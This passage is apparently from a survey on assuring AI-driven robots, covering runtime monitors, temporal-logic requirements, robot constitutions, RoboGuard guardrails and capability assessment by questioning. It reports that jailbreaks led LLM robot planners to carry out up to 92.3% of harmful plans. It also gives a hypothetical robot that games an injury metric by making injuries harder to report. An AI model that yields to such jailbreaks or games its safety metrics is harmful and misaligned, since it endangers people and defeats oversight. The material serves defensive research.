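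Critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. They acknowledge that it may not be possible to model human behaviour both accurately and clearly.

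The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea since 2024 through its *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA wrote on the programme's original web page that success would depend on showing that its "gatekeeper", which checks an AI system's output before use, works in a safety-critical domain. The plans included energy networks and clinical trials.

The programme has since changed course because AI has progressed faster than expected and an early international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, according to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part and moved the money to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. According to its updated page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, although first-round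 projects continue, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a later target. The change was a response to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failed experiment, but the central claim remains untested on the kind of machine it was meant for. The work on security is still useful for runtime assurance, since a monitor is useless if an attacker can rewrite it. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

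### Guarding general-purpose systems from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to take this approach with AI in general. They consider it intractable to align an opaque AI system (train it to behave reliably as people intend), because training leaves a huge number of defects that are each rare. They advise treating the AI as an untrusted box, checking its outputs from outside and designing the whole system so that no single failure causes an accident. They argue for this position but report no experiments. The robot tests support it for physical control, since the delivery robot stayed within its limit on the test track although its neural network had no safety proof.

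The approach is also easier to apply to a complete machine than to its parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers can specify that a car must not collide with anything even when they cannot write a specification for its object detector.

Outside checks become weaker as AI takes on more tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need AI too, because little else can interpret a camera image. They ask for a guard that differs from the main system and is demonstrably more reliable. But a neural-network guard is no longer a small verified part, and updates can change its behaviour too.

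For general-purpose agents, they concede that correctness is hard to specify and to check, and that a system's capabilities can lead to harm even when the system has no fault. One application that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a household robot, whose specification includes that no harm comes to people. Like the hospital robot, it can obey every limit on speed and force and still do harm, for instance by pouring bleach into a drinking glass or handing someone the wrong pills. Whether such an action is harmful depends on what is in the bottle, who is in the house and what happens an hour later.

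Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm can stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. For example, a robot that must keep the number of reported injuries low could meet the target by making injuries harder to report.

Limits on speed and force are still worth enforcing in a household robot, because they hold after every update and reduce the damage a bad plan can do. But they don't stop the robot from mishandling the bleach or the pills. The advice to stop trying to align AI models goes too far for such a robot, because good decisions by the main controller are the only protection against harms that the monitor cannot detect.

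## Turning a user's task into requirements that can be checked

The designer of a hospital robot cannot specify in advance which room would be wrong for a delivery, but once a nurse orders medicine for room 12, any other room is wrong. Srivastava and Fainekos therefore want systems to work out safety properties after release, with feedback from the user, and to keep updating those properties while the robot works. They list this among the major open questions.

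*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) implements most of such a process for a model of a two-wheeled vehicle. The user types a request, and a language model translates it into a formal requirement. Fixed grammar rules turn the requirement back into English so the user can confirm it, and a synthesis procedure then produces a controller that meets it. The user can interrupt the vehicle and give it a new requirement. If the controller may later learn or change, a monitor also has to check each run against the requirement.

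### The order as a formula

Suppose the nurse wants to be sure that "the medicine reaches room 12 within ten minutes and never exceeds 8 °C". Temporal logic, which engineers also use to derive cruise controllers, can express this with two operators. "Eventually", written F, means that something is true at one moment at least. "Always", written G, means that it is true at every moment. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and clock times, so the order becomes

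F[0,10] (medicine in room 12) and G[0,10] (temperature ≤ 8).

The left half requires the medicine to be in room 12 at some moment in the first ten minutes. The right half requires the temperature to be at most 8 °C throughout those ten minutes.

The formula settles several things that the nurse didn't mention. The clock starts when the nurse gives the order, not when the robot leaves the pharmacy. The temperature limit still applies after an early delivery, even if the nurse has taken the medicine out to warm it for an injection. A third operator, "until", could end the limit at delivery. A robot that carries the tray into room 12 and straight out again also satisfies the formula. The person or program that writes the formula has to make such choices, and the nurse may not know about them.

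### How accurately language models translate

Testing translation at scale is hard because somebody has to judge whether each formula matches the English. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoEval, a test that needs no human grader and can generate an unlimited supply of new formulas. AutoEval generates a random formula and asks a language model to describe it in English. The same model, without access to the original formula, then translates the description back into a formula. A theorem prover or similar program checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

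Karia and colleagues tested 17 models. None got even half of the logical formulas with more than 20 operators right, except on the simplest type of formula, which the researchers had used to tune their instructions. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also did poorly on a smaller set. Small omissions can change a formula's meaning. For example, if a model translates "some humans are not dependent on coffee" and leaves out "human", the formula is true as long as something, human or not, doesn't depend on coffee.

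A correct round trip is good evidence that both translations are right, because a model that described the formula wrongly would have to make a second mistake that cancels the first. But AutoEval covers ordinary logic and text patterns, not temporal logic. It also starts from a formula, so the English is the model's own careful description, not a nurse's hurried request. The nurse's order has only three operators, so it is far easier than the formulas the models failed on.

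Bayat and colleagues tested how well newer models translate English into temporal logic, using 5,900 sentences paired with formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 63 per cent, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1". When the researchers replaced these with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48 per cent right. These figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary orders, because many of the formulas came from a random generator and are stranger than a hospital's requests would be. Translation was still the weak step. The software found a controller for 97 per cent of the correct translations it could handle, and every one of those controllers met its requirement.

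Real requirements give somewhat better results. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models five times on each of 15 requirements from real software documents. Accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The failures clustered in a few requirements, and long sentences were not always the hardest. All the models correctly translated a complicated rule about retrying a failed step until one of several things happened. But only 17 per cent of attempts succeeded on a short rule that permits manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one of them does hold. A hospital could have the same problem with "the robot may enter the ward except during visiting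 hours". The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. If that part were "never exceeds 8 °C", the monitor would report success for medicine that arrived on time but had spoiled.

### Whether users notice a wrong requirement

Translations are often wrong, so the user's confirmation is an important check. In Bayat and colleagues' design, fixed rules turn the formula into the sentence the user sees, so a language model's paraphrase cannot hide an error in the formula. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way.

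Experiments suggest that people are poor at checking formal requirements. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge whether every plan that met a given requirement would win a team a simple game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, the participants were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. They leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid requirements but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, which is a problem for any system that relies on users to approve requirements by reading them in English.

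Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people by making them work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to construct runs of the game before answering, and some of these also had a monitor that checked whether each run met the requirement. Average accuracy was 65 per cent with two possible answers, and neither kind of help made a significant difference. (The researchers counted it as a wrong answer when someone with the monitor gave up and guessed, which may hide some benefit.)

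These requirements were much harder to read than the nurse's. Hurley and colleagues used formulas of 43 to 97 symbols, and the participants were checking a goal somebody else had set. A nurse would probably notice "room 21" in a one-line confirmation, but a busy nurse seems much less likely to notice that the temperature limit is missing or that the clock starts at the wrong moment.

It may work better to show users behaviour and ask whether they would accept it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method that starts with every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It picks two of these formulas, finds a run that satisfies only one, and asks the user about that run, so the user never has to read a formula. In the paper's example, a delivery robot picks up two objects, one after the other,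 and then makes a delivery. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follows each pickup, while the other also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. If the user rejects the run, the method discards the first formula.

Roy and Huang proved that the method finds the right requirement if it is among the candidates and the method compares them all. In tests, it found all 36 target requirements, from up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 more questions on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when the runs had to be feasible in a particular environment. However, the user in these tests was a program that never gave a wrong answer. The method also considers only the events that someone has listed for it, so if temperature isn't on the list, it can't learn that the medicine has to stay cold.

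A dozen or more questions would be reasonable for a rule that a ward will use for months, but too many for a single delivery. One well-chosen example may be enough there: "The robot brings the medicine to room 12 after eight minutes, finds nobody there and takes it back to the pharmacy. Is that all right?"

### What users leave unsaid

A nurse who sends a robot to deliver medicine doesn't tell it to keep the tray level or not to leave the medicine within a child's reach. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give similar examples from the home: a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, and someone with a nut allergy must not get peanuts. Nobody can list all such rules by hand, so the researchers had AI models generate them.

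The researchers started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in the new scene, along with a rule against the bad ones. One rule for the chainsaw was never to point it at a living being while it is running. The researchers combined such rules into "constitutions", lists in plain English that a robot's AI model reads before it judges an instruction.

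Rules often forbid too much. A ban on injuring humans, read strictly, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. In a further step, a language model therefore looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to cover it. For one constitution, this raised agreement with human judgements about which instructions are undesirable from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than with human-written constitutions or none.

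These rules cover far more than a nurse would think to mention, but they are much harder to enforce than the temperature limit. A thermometer can show whether the medicine is above 8 °C, but only another AI model, which may be wrong, can judge whether an instruction breaks a rule against causing distress.

The right rules also depend on where the robot works. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model, released in July 2026, that can stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resume work once the area is clear. In a busy hospital corridor, a robot following that rule might stop too often to complete any deliveries. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit a constitution before anyone uses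 it.

### When the user's wishes endanger other people

A user's confirmation offers no protection if the user wants something harmful. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which gives the designer's safety rules priority over the user's request. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

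While the robot works, a language model reads these rules together with the robot's current map of rooms, objects and people, and writes temporal-logic requirements for that place. If the map shows a person in a certain region, a requirement may be that the robot never drives there. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the requirements. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that obeys them and aims to keep as much of the original plan as possible. The language model that writes the requirements is not given the user's request, so the user cannot use the request to make it drop a rule.

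Ravichandran and colleagues asked a robot's planner for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or running into someone. The planner nearly always refused direct requests. When they used jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's safety training, the robot carried out up to 92.3 per cent of the harmful plans in simulation. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent, or to 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings and adapt to them. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and on the real robot.

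Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that RoboGuard always returns a plan that meets the generated requirements. The remaining failures therefore came from requirements that were missing or wrong. In some tests, for instance, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when the model wrote the requirements without first reasoning step by step. The requirements also depend on the map, because RoboGuard cannot write a rule to protect a person who isn't on it.

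Hospital conflicts are usually less clear-cut than these attacks. A nurse may want the robot to take urgent medicine through a corridor where patients are learning to walk again. If a general rule keeps the robot out of that corridor, putting the rule first protects those patients but delays the medicine for the patient who needs it. RoboGuard has no way to weigh these patients' needs against each other, so the hospital has to decide in advance which rules can be relaxed in an emergency, and by whom.

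### Scoring a run by its distance from violation

Once the nurse and the hospital have settled the requirement, a monitor can check each delivery against it. A simple monitor reports only pass or fail, but a monitor for signal temporal logic can also report how close the delivery came to failing.

For the temperature limit, the score at each moment is 8 minus the temperature in °C. Readings of 5, 6.5 and 7.2 °C score 3, 1.5 and 0.8. Since "always" has to hold at every moment, the run's score is the lowest of these, a margin of 0.8 °C. A fourth reading of 8.4 °C would lower the run's score to −0.4, meaning it broke the limit by 0.4 °C.

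By contrast, an "eventually" requirement only has to be met at one moment, so its margin is the highest score reached at any moment. Suppose the medicine counts as delivered when the tray is within 1 metre of the bedside table in room 12. The score at each moment is 1 minus the tray's distance from the table in metres. If the closest the tray gets is 0.4 metres, the margin is 0.6.

When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is usually the smaller of the two. Here that would mean comparing degrees with metres, so the hospital should either report the two margins separately or divide each by a difference that matters in practice before comparing them.

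The margin covers only the moments when the sensor took a reading. If the temperature can rise by at most 0.5 °C between readings, it may have reached 7.7 °C after the reading of 7.2 °C, so the guaranteed margin is only 0.3 °C.

While the robot is on its way, the temperature margin can only shrink, and a violation is final as soon as it occurs. The delivery score can only improve, so the monitor cannot report a missed deadline until the ten minutes are over. To warn earlier, it has to predict whether the robot will be late. For example, a robot with 90 metres to go, one minute left and a top speed of 1 metre per second will miss the deadline.

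### Changing the destination

Suppose the patient has moved and the nurse changes the destination to room 14 before the robot sets off. The robot gets there in seven minutes, stops 0.4 metres from the correct bedside table and keeps the medicine at or below 7.2 °C. The delivery is correct, with margins of 0.6 metres and 0.8 °C.

If nobody has updated the monitor, it still measures the distance to the table in room 12. If the closest the tray came to that table was 9 metres, the delivery score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the monitor reports a clear failure. If the robot had ignored the change and gone to room 12, the same monitor would have reported success. A monitor that predicts missed deliveries and can switch to a fallback controller might stop the robot on its way to the right patient.

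The update should change the room and nothing else. If software treats "take it to room 14 instead" as a complete new order, the temperature limit disappears, because the nurse didn't repeat it. To prevent this, the hospital can store each rule with its scope and the person or organisation responsible for it:

| Rule | Applies to | Who sets it | Effect of the new destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the speed limit and keep fire exits clear | Every task | Manufacturer and hospital | None |
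| Keep the medicine at or below 8 °C | Every delivery of this medicine | Pharmacy | None |
| Reach the room within ten minutes | This order | Nurse | New room; the nurse confirms the deadline |

The temperature limit depends on the medicine, so the software should take it from the pharmacy's records rather than rely on the nurse to mention it. The manufacturer can verify before release that the robot obeys the speed limit, but the robot also needs a map of the building to keep fire exits clear. RoboGuard handles rules that depend on a map by keeping the designer's wording fixed and generating new requirements whenever the map changes.

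The nurse has to decide whether the change also resets the deadline. If it comes six minutes into the delivery, the robot may have four minutes left or a full ten, depending on whether the patient needs the medicine by a certain time. The software should prompt the nurse for this decision and record when the new requirement took effect. Otherwise, someone reviewing the log later may judge the first six minutes, when the robot was correctly heading for room 12, by an order the nurse had not yet given.

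## Finding out what a system can do by questioning it

A hospital can state exactly what a delivery should achieve and still not know whether its robot can do it. A nurse would ask a new porter a few questions before handing over the medicine, such as whether they can get through the fire doors and where they put the tray while opening them. A robot often can't answer in words because it has no record of what its actions require. An assessor can instead put it in a simulated situation, give it instructions and watch what happens.

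Questioning a system is the main technique of user-driven assessment, the repeated assessment of a particular system in its user's own terms, for the task and place the user has in mind. The approach follows a principle Siddharth Srivastava set out in 2021, that an AI system should make it easy for its operators to learn how to use it safely. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019; final version 2021) shows that this requires little of the maker. The system has to accept a starting situation and a sequence of instructions, run the sequence in a simulator, and report how many steps it completed and the final situation. The maker also has to publish the list of instructions, which users need anyway, but can keep the code and the learned parameters secret.

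The user's side supplies a vocabulary, which is a list of yes/no facts such as "the door is locked". Each fact needs a small program that checks whether it is true in the simulator.

### Describing how a robot opens a door

A capability description states what a system can do, under which conditions and with what results. If chance affects the results, it also gives the probability of each one.

Suppose the hospital robot has an instruction called "open door", and the ward's vocabulary has four facts: the robot is at the door, the door is locked, the door is open, and the robot is carrying a tray. In the instruction's condition, each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. In its result, each fact becomes true, becomes false or stays as it was. That makes nine combinations for each fact, but two are redundant, because a fact that already had to be true cannot become true, and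 likewise for false. The remaining seven give 7⁴ = 2,401 candidate descriptions of a single instruction. With two instructions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million.

The assessor can rule out most of these candidates quickly by choosing the right tests. Suppose two candidates are identical except that one allows the robot to open the door only if it isn't carrying a tray, while in the other the tray makes no difference. A test with a tray separates them, but a test without one doesn't, because both candidates then predict that the door will open. If the door opens when the robot is carrying a tray, the assessor can discard every candidate that requires the robot to have no tray, which is 2,187 of the 6,561.

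A failure tells the assessor less. If the door stays shut, the tray may be the reason, but so may the lock. The assessor therefore looks for one situation in which the instruction works and then changes one fact at a time:

| Robot at door | Door locked | Door open | Carrying a tray | What happens | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | The door opens | The instruction works here |
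| No | No | No | No | The robot fails | It must be at the door |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The robot fails | The door must be unlocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The robot fails | The door must be closed |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The door opens and the tray ends up on the floor | A tray is no obstacle, but the robot puts it down |

Once the assessor has found a situation that works, these five runs are enough to determine the whole description. If the robot is at a closed, unlocked door, it can open the door, and afterwards it isn't carrying a tray. A nurse needs to know about the tray because the robot may have dropped medicine on the corridor floor. The assessor would never discover this effect by testing the robot only without a tray.

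The shortcut relies on the robot doing the same thing every time and on the simulator being able to set each fact separately. Finding the first situation that works can also take up to 16 attempts.

### Finding questions with a planner

A person can work out the tests for one instruction and four facts, but not for ten instructions and a hundred facts. Reaching the situation that separates two candidates may also take several instructions. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which Verma and colleagues introduced, uses a planner to do this work.

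The algorithm takes two candidate descriptions and sets up a planning problem with two copies of the world, one for each candidate. Every instruction changes both copies. The goal is to reach a point where some fact is true in one copy and false in the other, or where only one candidate allows the next instruction. An ordinary planner looks for a sequence of instructions that reaches this goal, and the algorithm uses that sequence as its question. If the system completes the sequence, the result rules out at least one of the two candidates. If it fails partway, the algorithm looks for a situation in which the failed instruction works and changes the facts one by one, as in the door example.

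A question can look odd, as when the algorithm in one of Verma and colleagues' examples tells a delivery system to load the same package onto the same truck twice. The system completes the first step and stops, with the package in the truck. This shows that loading removes the package from the depot and is possible only while the package is there.

The algorithm avoids listing millions of candidates by starting with an empty description and filling in one slot at a time. A slot is the place for one fact in an instruction's condition or result, and it has three possible forms. When an answer rules out a form, the algorithm also discards every fuller description that contains it. The number of questions therefore grows with the number of slots, which is far smaller than the number of candidates.

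Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when some sequence from the chosen starting situation separates the two candidates. They also prove that the algorithm never discards a correct description and always finishes with one or more descriptions equivalent to the system's true behaviour. These guarantees hold under four assumptions. An instruction must have the same result whenever the situation is the same. The vocabulary must be able to express the true conditions and results of each instruction. Each condition must be a plain list of facts joined by "and". The simulator must report correctly. A guarantee needs restrictions like these because *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* proves that black-box tests cannot in general certify a rule for every case.

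The researchers tried the algorithm on ten planning problems from international competitions without showing it the true descriptions. The table gives five of the problems.

| Problem | Facts | Instructions | Slots | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot moves balls) | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistics (parcel delivery) | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
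| Barman (mixing drinks) | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

Questions took 5 to 25 milliseconds on average, except in Freecell, where they took more than two seconds. An earlier method, FAMA, infers descriptions from recorded runs. When Verma and colleagues gave it random runs, it sometimes came close to the right answer sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so a user would not know when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Barman and Freecell.

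These tests favoured the algorithm because the hidden descriptions had the same simple form as the ones it learns. Two further tests, both on puzzle games, were closer to practice. The system reported each situation as a picture, and the researchers wrote programs to recognise the facts in it. The algorithm found the correct description in both games, after an average of 201 questions in one and 252 in the other. After an update, an assessor can repeat the whole procedure or reassess only the parts that are likely to have changed.

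### Capabilities that nobody has named

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm assumes that the maker's instructions mean something to the user. For a program that plays a video game, the instructions are keys on a keyboard. A list of keys doesn't show whether the program can win a fight, because that depends on how well it plans. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) drop this assumption in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* and let the assessor discover capabilities that nobody has named.

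The main example is a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which a hero must defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door. The method first gives the game-playing program random tasks and records every situation it passes through. It translates these into the user's vocabulary and merges neighbouring situations that now look the same. Each remaining change from one situation to the next is a candidate capability. For instance, if the monster is alive in one situation and defeated in the next, the program can apparently defeat monsters. The method then replaces particular squares and objects with general terms and combines the candidates that match.

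A few recordings rarely show every condition, so the method uses questions from the Agent Interrogation Algorithm to find the rest. The new capabilities have no instructions to put in sequence, so each question instead tests whether the program can get from one given situation to another in its own way. The finished description of defeating the monster says that the hero must be in the next square and the monster must be alive, and that afterwards the monster is defeated and its square is empty.

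Verma and colleagues prove that the finished list of capabilities fits all the recordings and that the program can do everything on it. With unlimited random recordings, the method finds every capability with probability 1, as long as each has some chance of appearing in them. The proofs assume that the surroundings don't change by themselves, that the assessor can see the full situation, that nothing depends on chance, and that the vocabulary can express the capabilities.

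They also require that the program can move between any two situations that look the same in the user's vocabulary. In the game, the vocabulary leaves out which way the hero is facing, although some keys depend on it. This does no harm, because the hero can turn round. A hospital vocabulary that left out the battery's charge would be a problem, because a robot with a flat battery would look the same as a charged one but couldn't get itself to the charger.

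The researchers tested the method on four games, with programs that search for a solution and programs that follow hand-written rules. The method needed more questions on larger boards. It also nearly always needed more questions for the rule-based programs than for the searching ones, because many of the proposed routes didn't fit the rules. However, the rule-based programs answered each question faster.

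### Whether people can use the descriptions

Verma and colleagues also ran a user study with the Zelda-like game. They recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. Everyone read the rules of the game. One group then read what each keyboard key does. For example, W turns the hero to face up or, if the hero is already facing up and nothing is in the way, moves the hero up one square. The other group read descriptions of the six capabilities that the method had found: going next to the monster, the key or the door, defeating the monster, picking up the key, and opening the door. Participants also chose a short label for each description, from five options for a keyboard key or eight for a capability.

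Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed pictures of the game at the start and at the end, and participants chose from five options how the hero could get from one to the other. The options were sequences of keys for one group and sequences of capabilities for the other. A sixth question included its own answer, and the researchers excluded everyone who still got it wrong. They analysed the answers of 41 people in the key group and 43 in the capability group.

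The capability group gave more correct answers and took less time. The difference in average time was statistically significant for all five questions, but the researchers report no significance test for accuracy. In the labelling task, all 43 people chose the right label for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91 per cent chose correctly and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84 per cent chose correctly and the rest thought the hero broke it.

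This is encouraging, but some of the time saved may come from having less to read, because the key group had to compare strings of ten or more keystrokes. The study also had no group that read descriptions written by a person. People did much worse at judging requirements written in temporal logic, perhaps because those requirements covered a whole game, while a capability description covers one step.

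The participants planned moves in a harmless game whose rules they had just read. A nurse has to notice from a description that the robot will leave the tray on the floor and realise that this matters, which the study didn't test.

### Results that depend on chance

Real robots sometimes fail at things they usually do well. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops the assumption that an instruction always has the same result. Its method, QACE, again uses a list of named capabilities from the maker.

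One example is a description of how a café robot picks up an item. To do this, the robot must have an empty arm and a charged battery, and be in the same place as the item. If it tries, with probability 0.7 it ends up holding the item, with probability 0.2 its battery runs out, and with probability 0.1 nothing changes.

A fixed sequence of instructions works poorly as a question for such a robot, because the second step may make no sense if the first one fails. QACE therefore uses conditional instructions. For example, the robot should pick up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, and go to the dishwasher if it is holding something and isn't already there. In the tests, the robot followed each set of instructions five times.

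QACE first works out the conditions and possible results. It ignores how likely each result is at this stage, because there are infinitely many possible probabilities and it could never eliminate them one at a time. It then estimates each probability by counting how often the result occurred. If the robot picked up the item in 35 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.7.

Verma and colleagues prove that every result in the learned description can occur if the vocabulary contains only facts that belong in the true description. If the vocabulary contains all of those facts, the learned description includes every possible result. The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs grows without limit, if the assessor can tell the results apart in at least one situation. For example, to detect that a robot sometimes puts its tray down, the assessor has to test it with a tray.

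In practice the number of runs is limited. With five facts and five repeats, QACE observes each capability at least 50 times. Suppose the robot drops the medicine once in 100 attempts. The chance of never seeing this in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the description would then omit it. A hospital that worries about a rare result needs many more runs than it would need to learn the common ones.

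The researchers tested QACE on five simulated systems: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, an emergency responder and a lift controller. QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and its descriptions stayed almost perfectly accurate on problems with twice as many objects. The researchers could run the closest earlier method, GLIB, on all the systems except the café robot. QACE needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that GLIB took to reach the accuracy at which it stopped improving. QACE was also faster on all four of these systems except the warehouse robot, where GLIB was slightly faster. When GLIB learned something wrong, it tended to repeat the same plan and so never found the mistake.

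### Agents built on language models

A language model that controls a robot is harder to describe than a planner because it may succeed from one side of a room and fail from the other for no obvious reason. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such systems. The method needs no list of capabilities, allows for chance, and drops the assumption that a condition is a list of facts joined by "and".

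The method describes a capability by what the system tries to achieve and everything that may happen when it tries. For example, a cleaning robot told to clean a room must have the vacuum cleaner and be either charged or at its charger. Half the time, the room ends up clean and the battery flat. A quarter of the time, the room is clean and the robot is at its charger. In the remaining quarter, the battery runs out and the room is still dirty.

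To choose its questions, the method keeps two descriptions of each capability. The pessimistic one covers only situations the assessor has already tried, while the optimistic one extends the observed results to untried situations. If the two predict very different outcomes for a series of tasks, trying those tasks will be informative. The method looks for such a series with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible series and concentrates on the promising ones. The system then attempts the chosen tasks 25 times. At the end, the user gets the pessimistic description, which is safer because it doesn't cover untried situations.

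Bramblett and colleagues prove that both descriptions account for everything observed, and that a finite number of further observations would make them agree. Once they agree, they also match the system's true behaviour, if the vocabulary can express that behaviour and the assessor has seen every possible result of every capability in every situation. The last condition is hard to meet, because four facts give 16 situations and 20 facts give more than a million. Many of these never arise, but an assessor of a real building is still unlikely to see all those that do. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the method moves towards a correct description than that any particular description is complete.

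The tests included a cooking game, a small maze that GPT-4.1-mini had to cross, and a table of blocks where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters controlled a simulated robot arm. The researchers compared the predicted probabilities with what the systems did in new trials. In the maze and the cooking game, the error was about 60 per cent lower than with randomly chosen tasks. It was only about 20 per cent lower for the robot arm, which behaved very erratically. On a block-stacking problem with a conventional planner, random tasks took 19 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

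Some of the learned descriptions would surprise a user. In the maze, GPT-4.1-mini reached the north-west quarter only 10 per cent of the time, and it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. When it started from the north-west, it fetched the blue key 80 per cent of the time, but it failed when it started close to the key. The robot arm put the green block on the yellow one in about 6 per cent of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40 per cent. If the two blocks were close together, its camera software often mistook the yellow one for the green.

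Both language models are small and well behind current ones, so we can infer little about today's agents from these success rates. The more lasting result is that the failures followed no general rule. Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise their findings into descriptions that would hold for any object and place, but the predictions were poor. The maze agent could fetch the key from some quarters but not from others with the same connections. A hospital with an agent like this would need a separate description for each door, because success at room 12 would be weak evidence of success at room 14.

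### Who supplies the vocabulary and the simulator

All four methods start from a vocabulary with working definitions. Their inventors treat choosing the words as a separate problem that other researchers are working on. In a hospital, nurses can decide that trays matter, but somebody else will probably have to write the program that detects whether the robot is carrying one. A robot maker or an association of hospitals could write one vocabulary for many wards and let each ward add its own facts.

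A fact missing from the vocabulary does more damage than a gap in the description. Suppose the robot can't open doors when the floor is wet, but the vocabulary has no fact for wet floors. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm then loses its guarantee, because the same instruction sometimes works and sometimes fails. QACE would record the failures as chance. If the floor was wet in a tenth of the test runs, the description would give a 90 per cent chance of success, which is too low for dry floors and far too high for wet ones. An unexplained failure rate is therefore a reason to look for a missing fact before accepting the rate.

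The simulator is a smaller burden for the maker, which usually has one already for its own tests. Verma and colleagues point out that giving assessors access to it lets a company keep its software private. But the maker's simulator doesn't contain the hospital's corridors, and someone has to add them. Errors in the simulator also carry over into the assessment. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot kept to its path in simulation but not in reality, so a capability description based on that simulation would have been wrong.

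Questioning the real robot avoids this problem, but it is slower and can be dangerous. For example, a test of whether the robot drops trays shouldn't use medicine that a patient needs. The QACE researchers think their method can work without a simulator where safety isn't at stake, but they leave open when real-world testing is safe. A sensible compromise would be to learn the description in simulation and then repeat a sample of the questions on the real robot, with an empty tray and at low speed. Bramblett and colleagues' method is harder to use this way because it needs to return to earlier situations at will.

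Users also need to be able to find the descriptions that matter to them. No nurse would have time to read about all the capabilities of a robot that has a hundred of them. The capability-discovery program lets users name the facts of interest in advance, so ward staff could ask only about doors and trays. A nurse would then see one or two sentences before giving an order, perhaps with a warning that the robot will put the tray down at any closed door on the way.

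## Reassessing a system after it has changed

A capability description goes out of date when the robot changes. If an update alters how the robot opens doors, a nurse who relies on last month's description may send medicine with a robot that now gets stuck at the fire door. Questioning the robot again from scratch would mostly produce the same answers. Differential assessment reassesses only the parts of the robot's behaviour that are likely to have changed. If the assessor misses a part that did change, an outdated statement stays in the description.

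### The rover that needs a full battery

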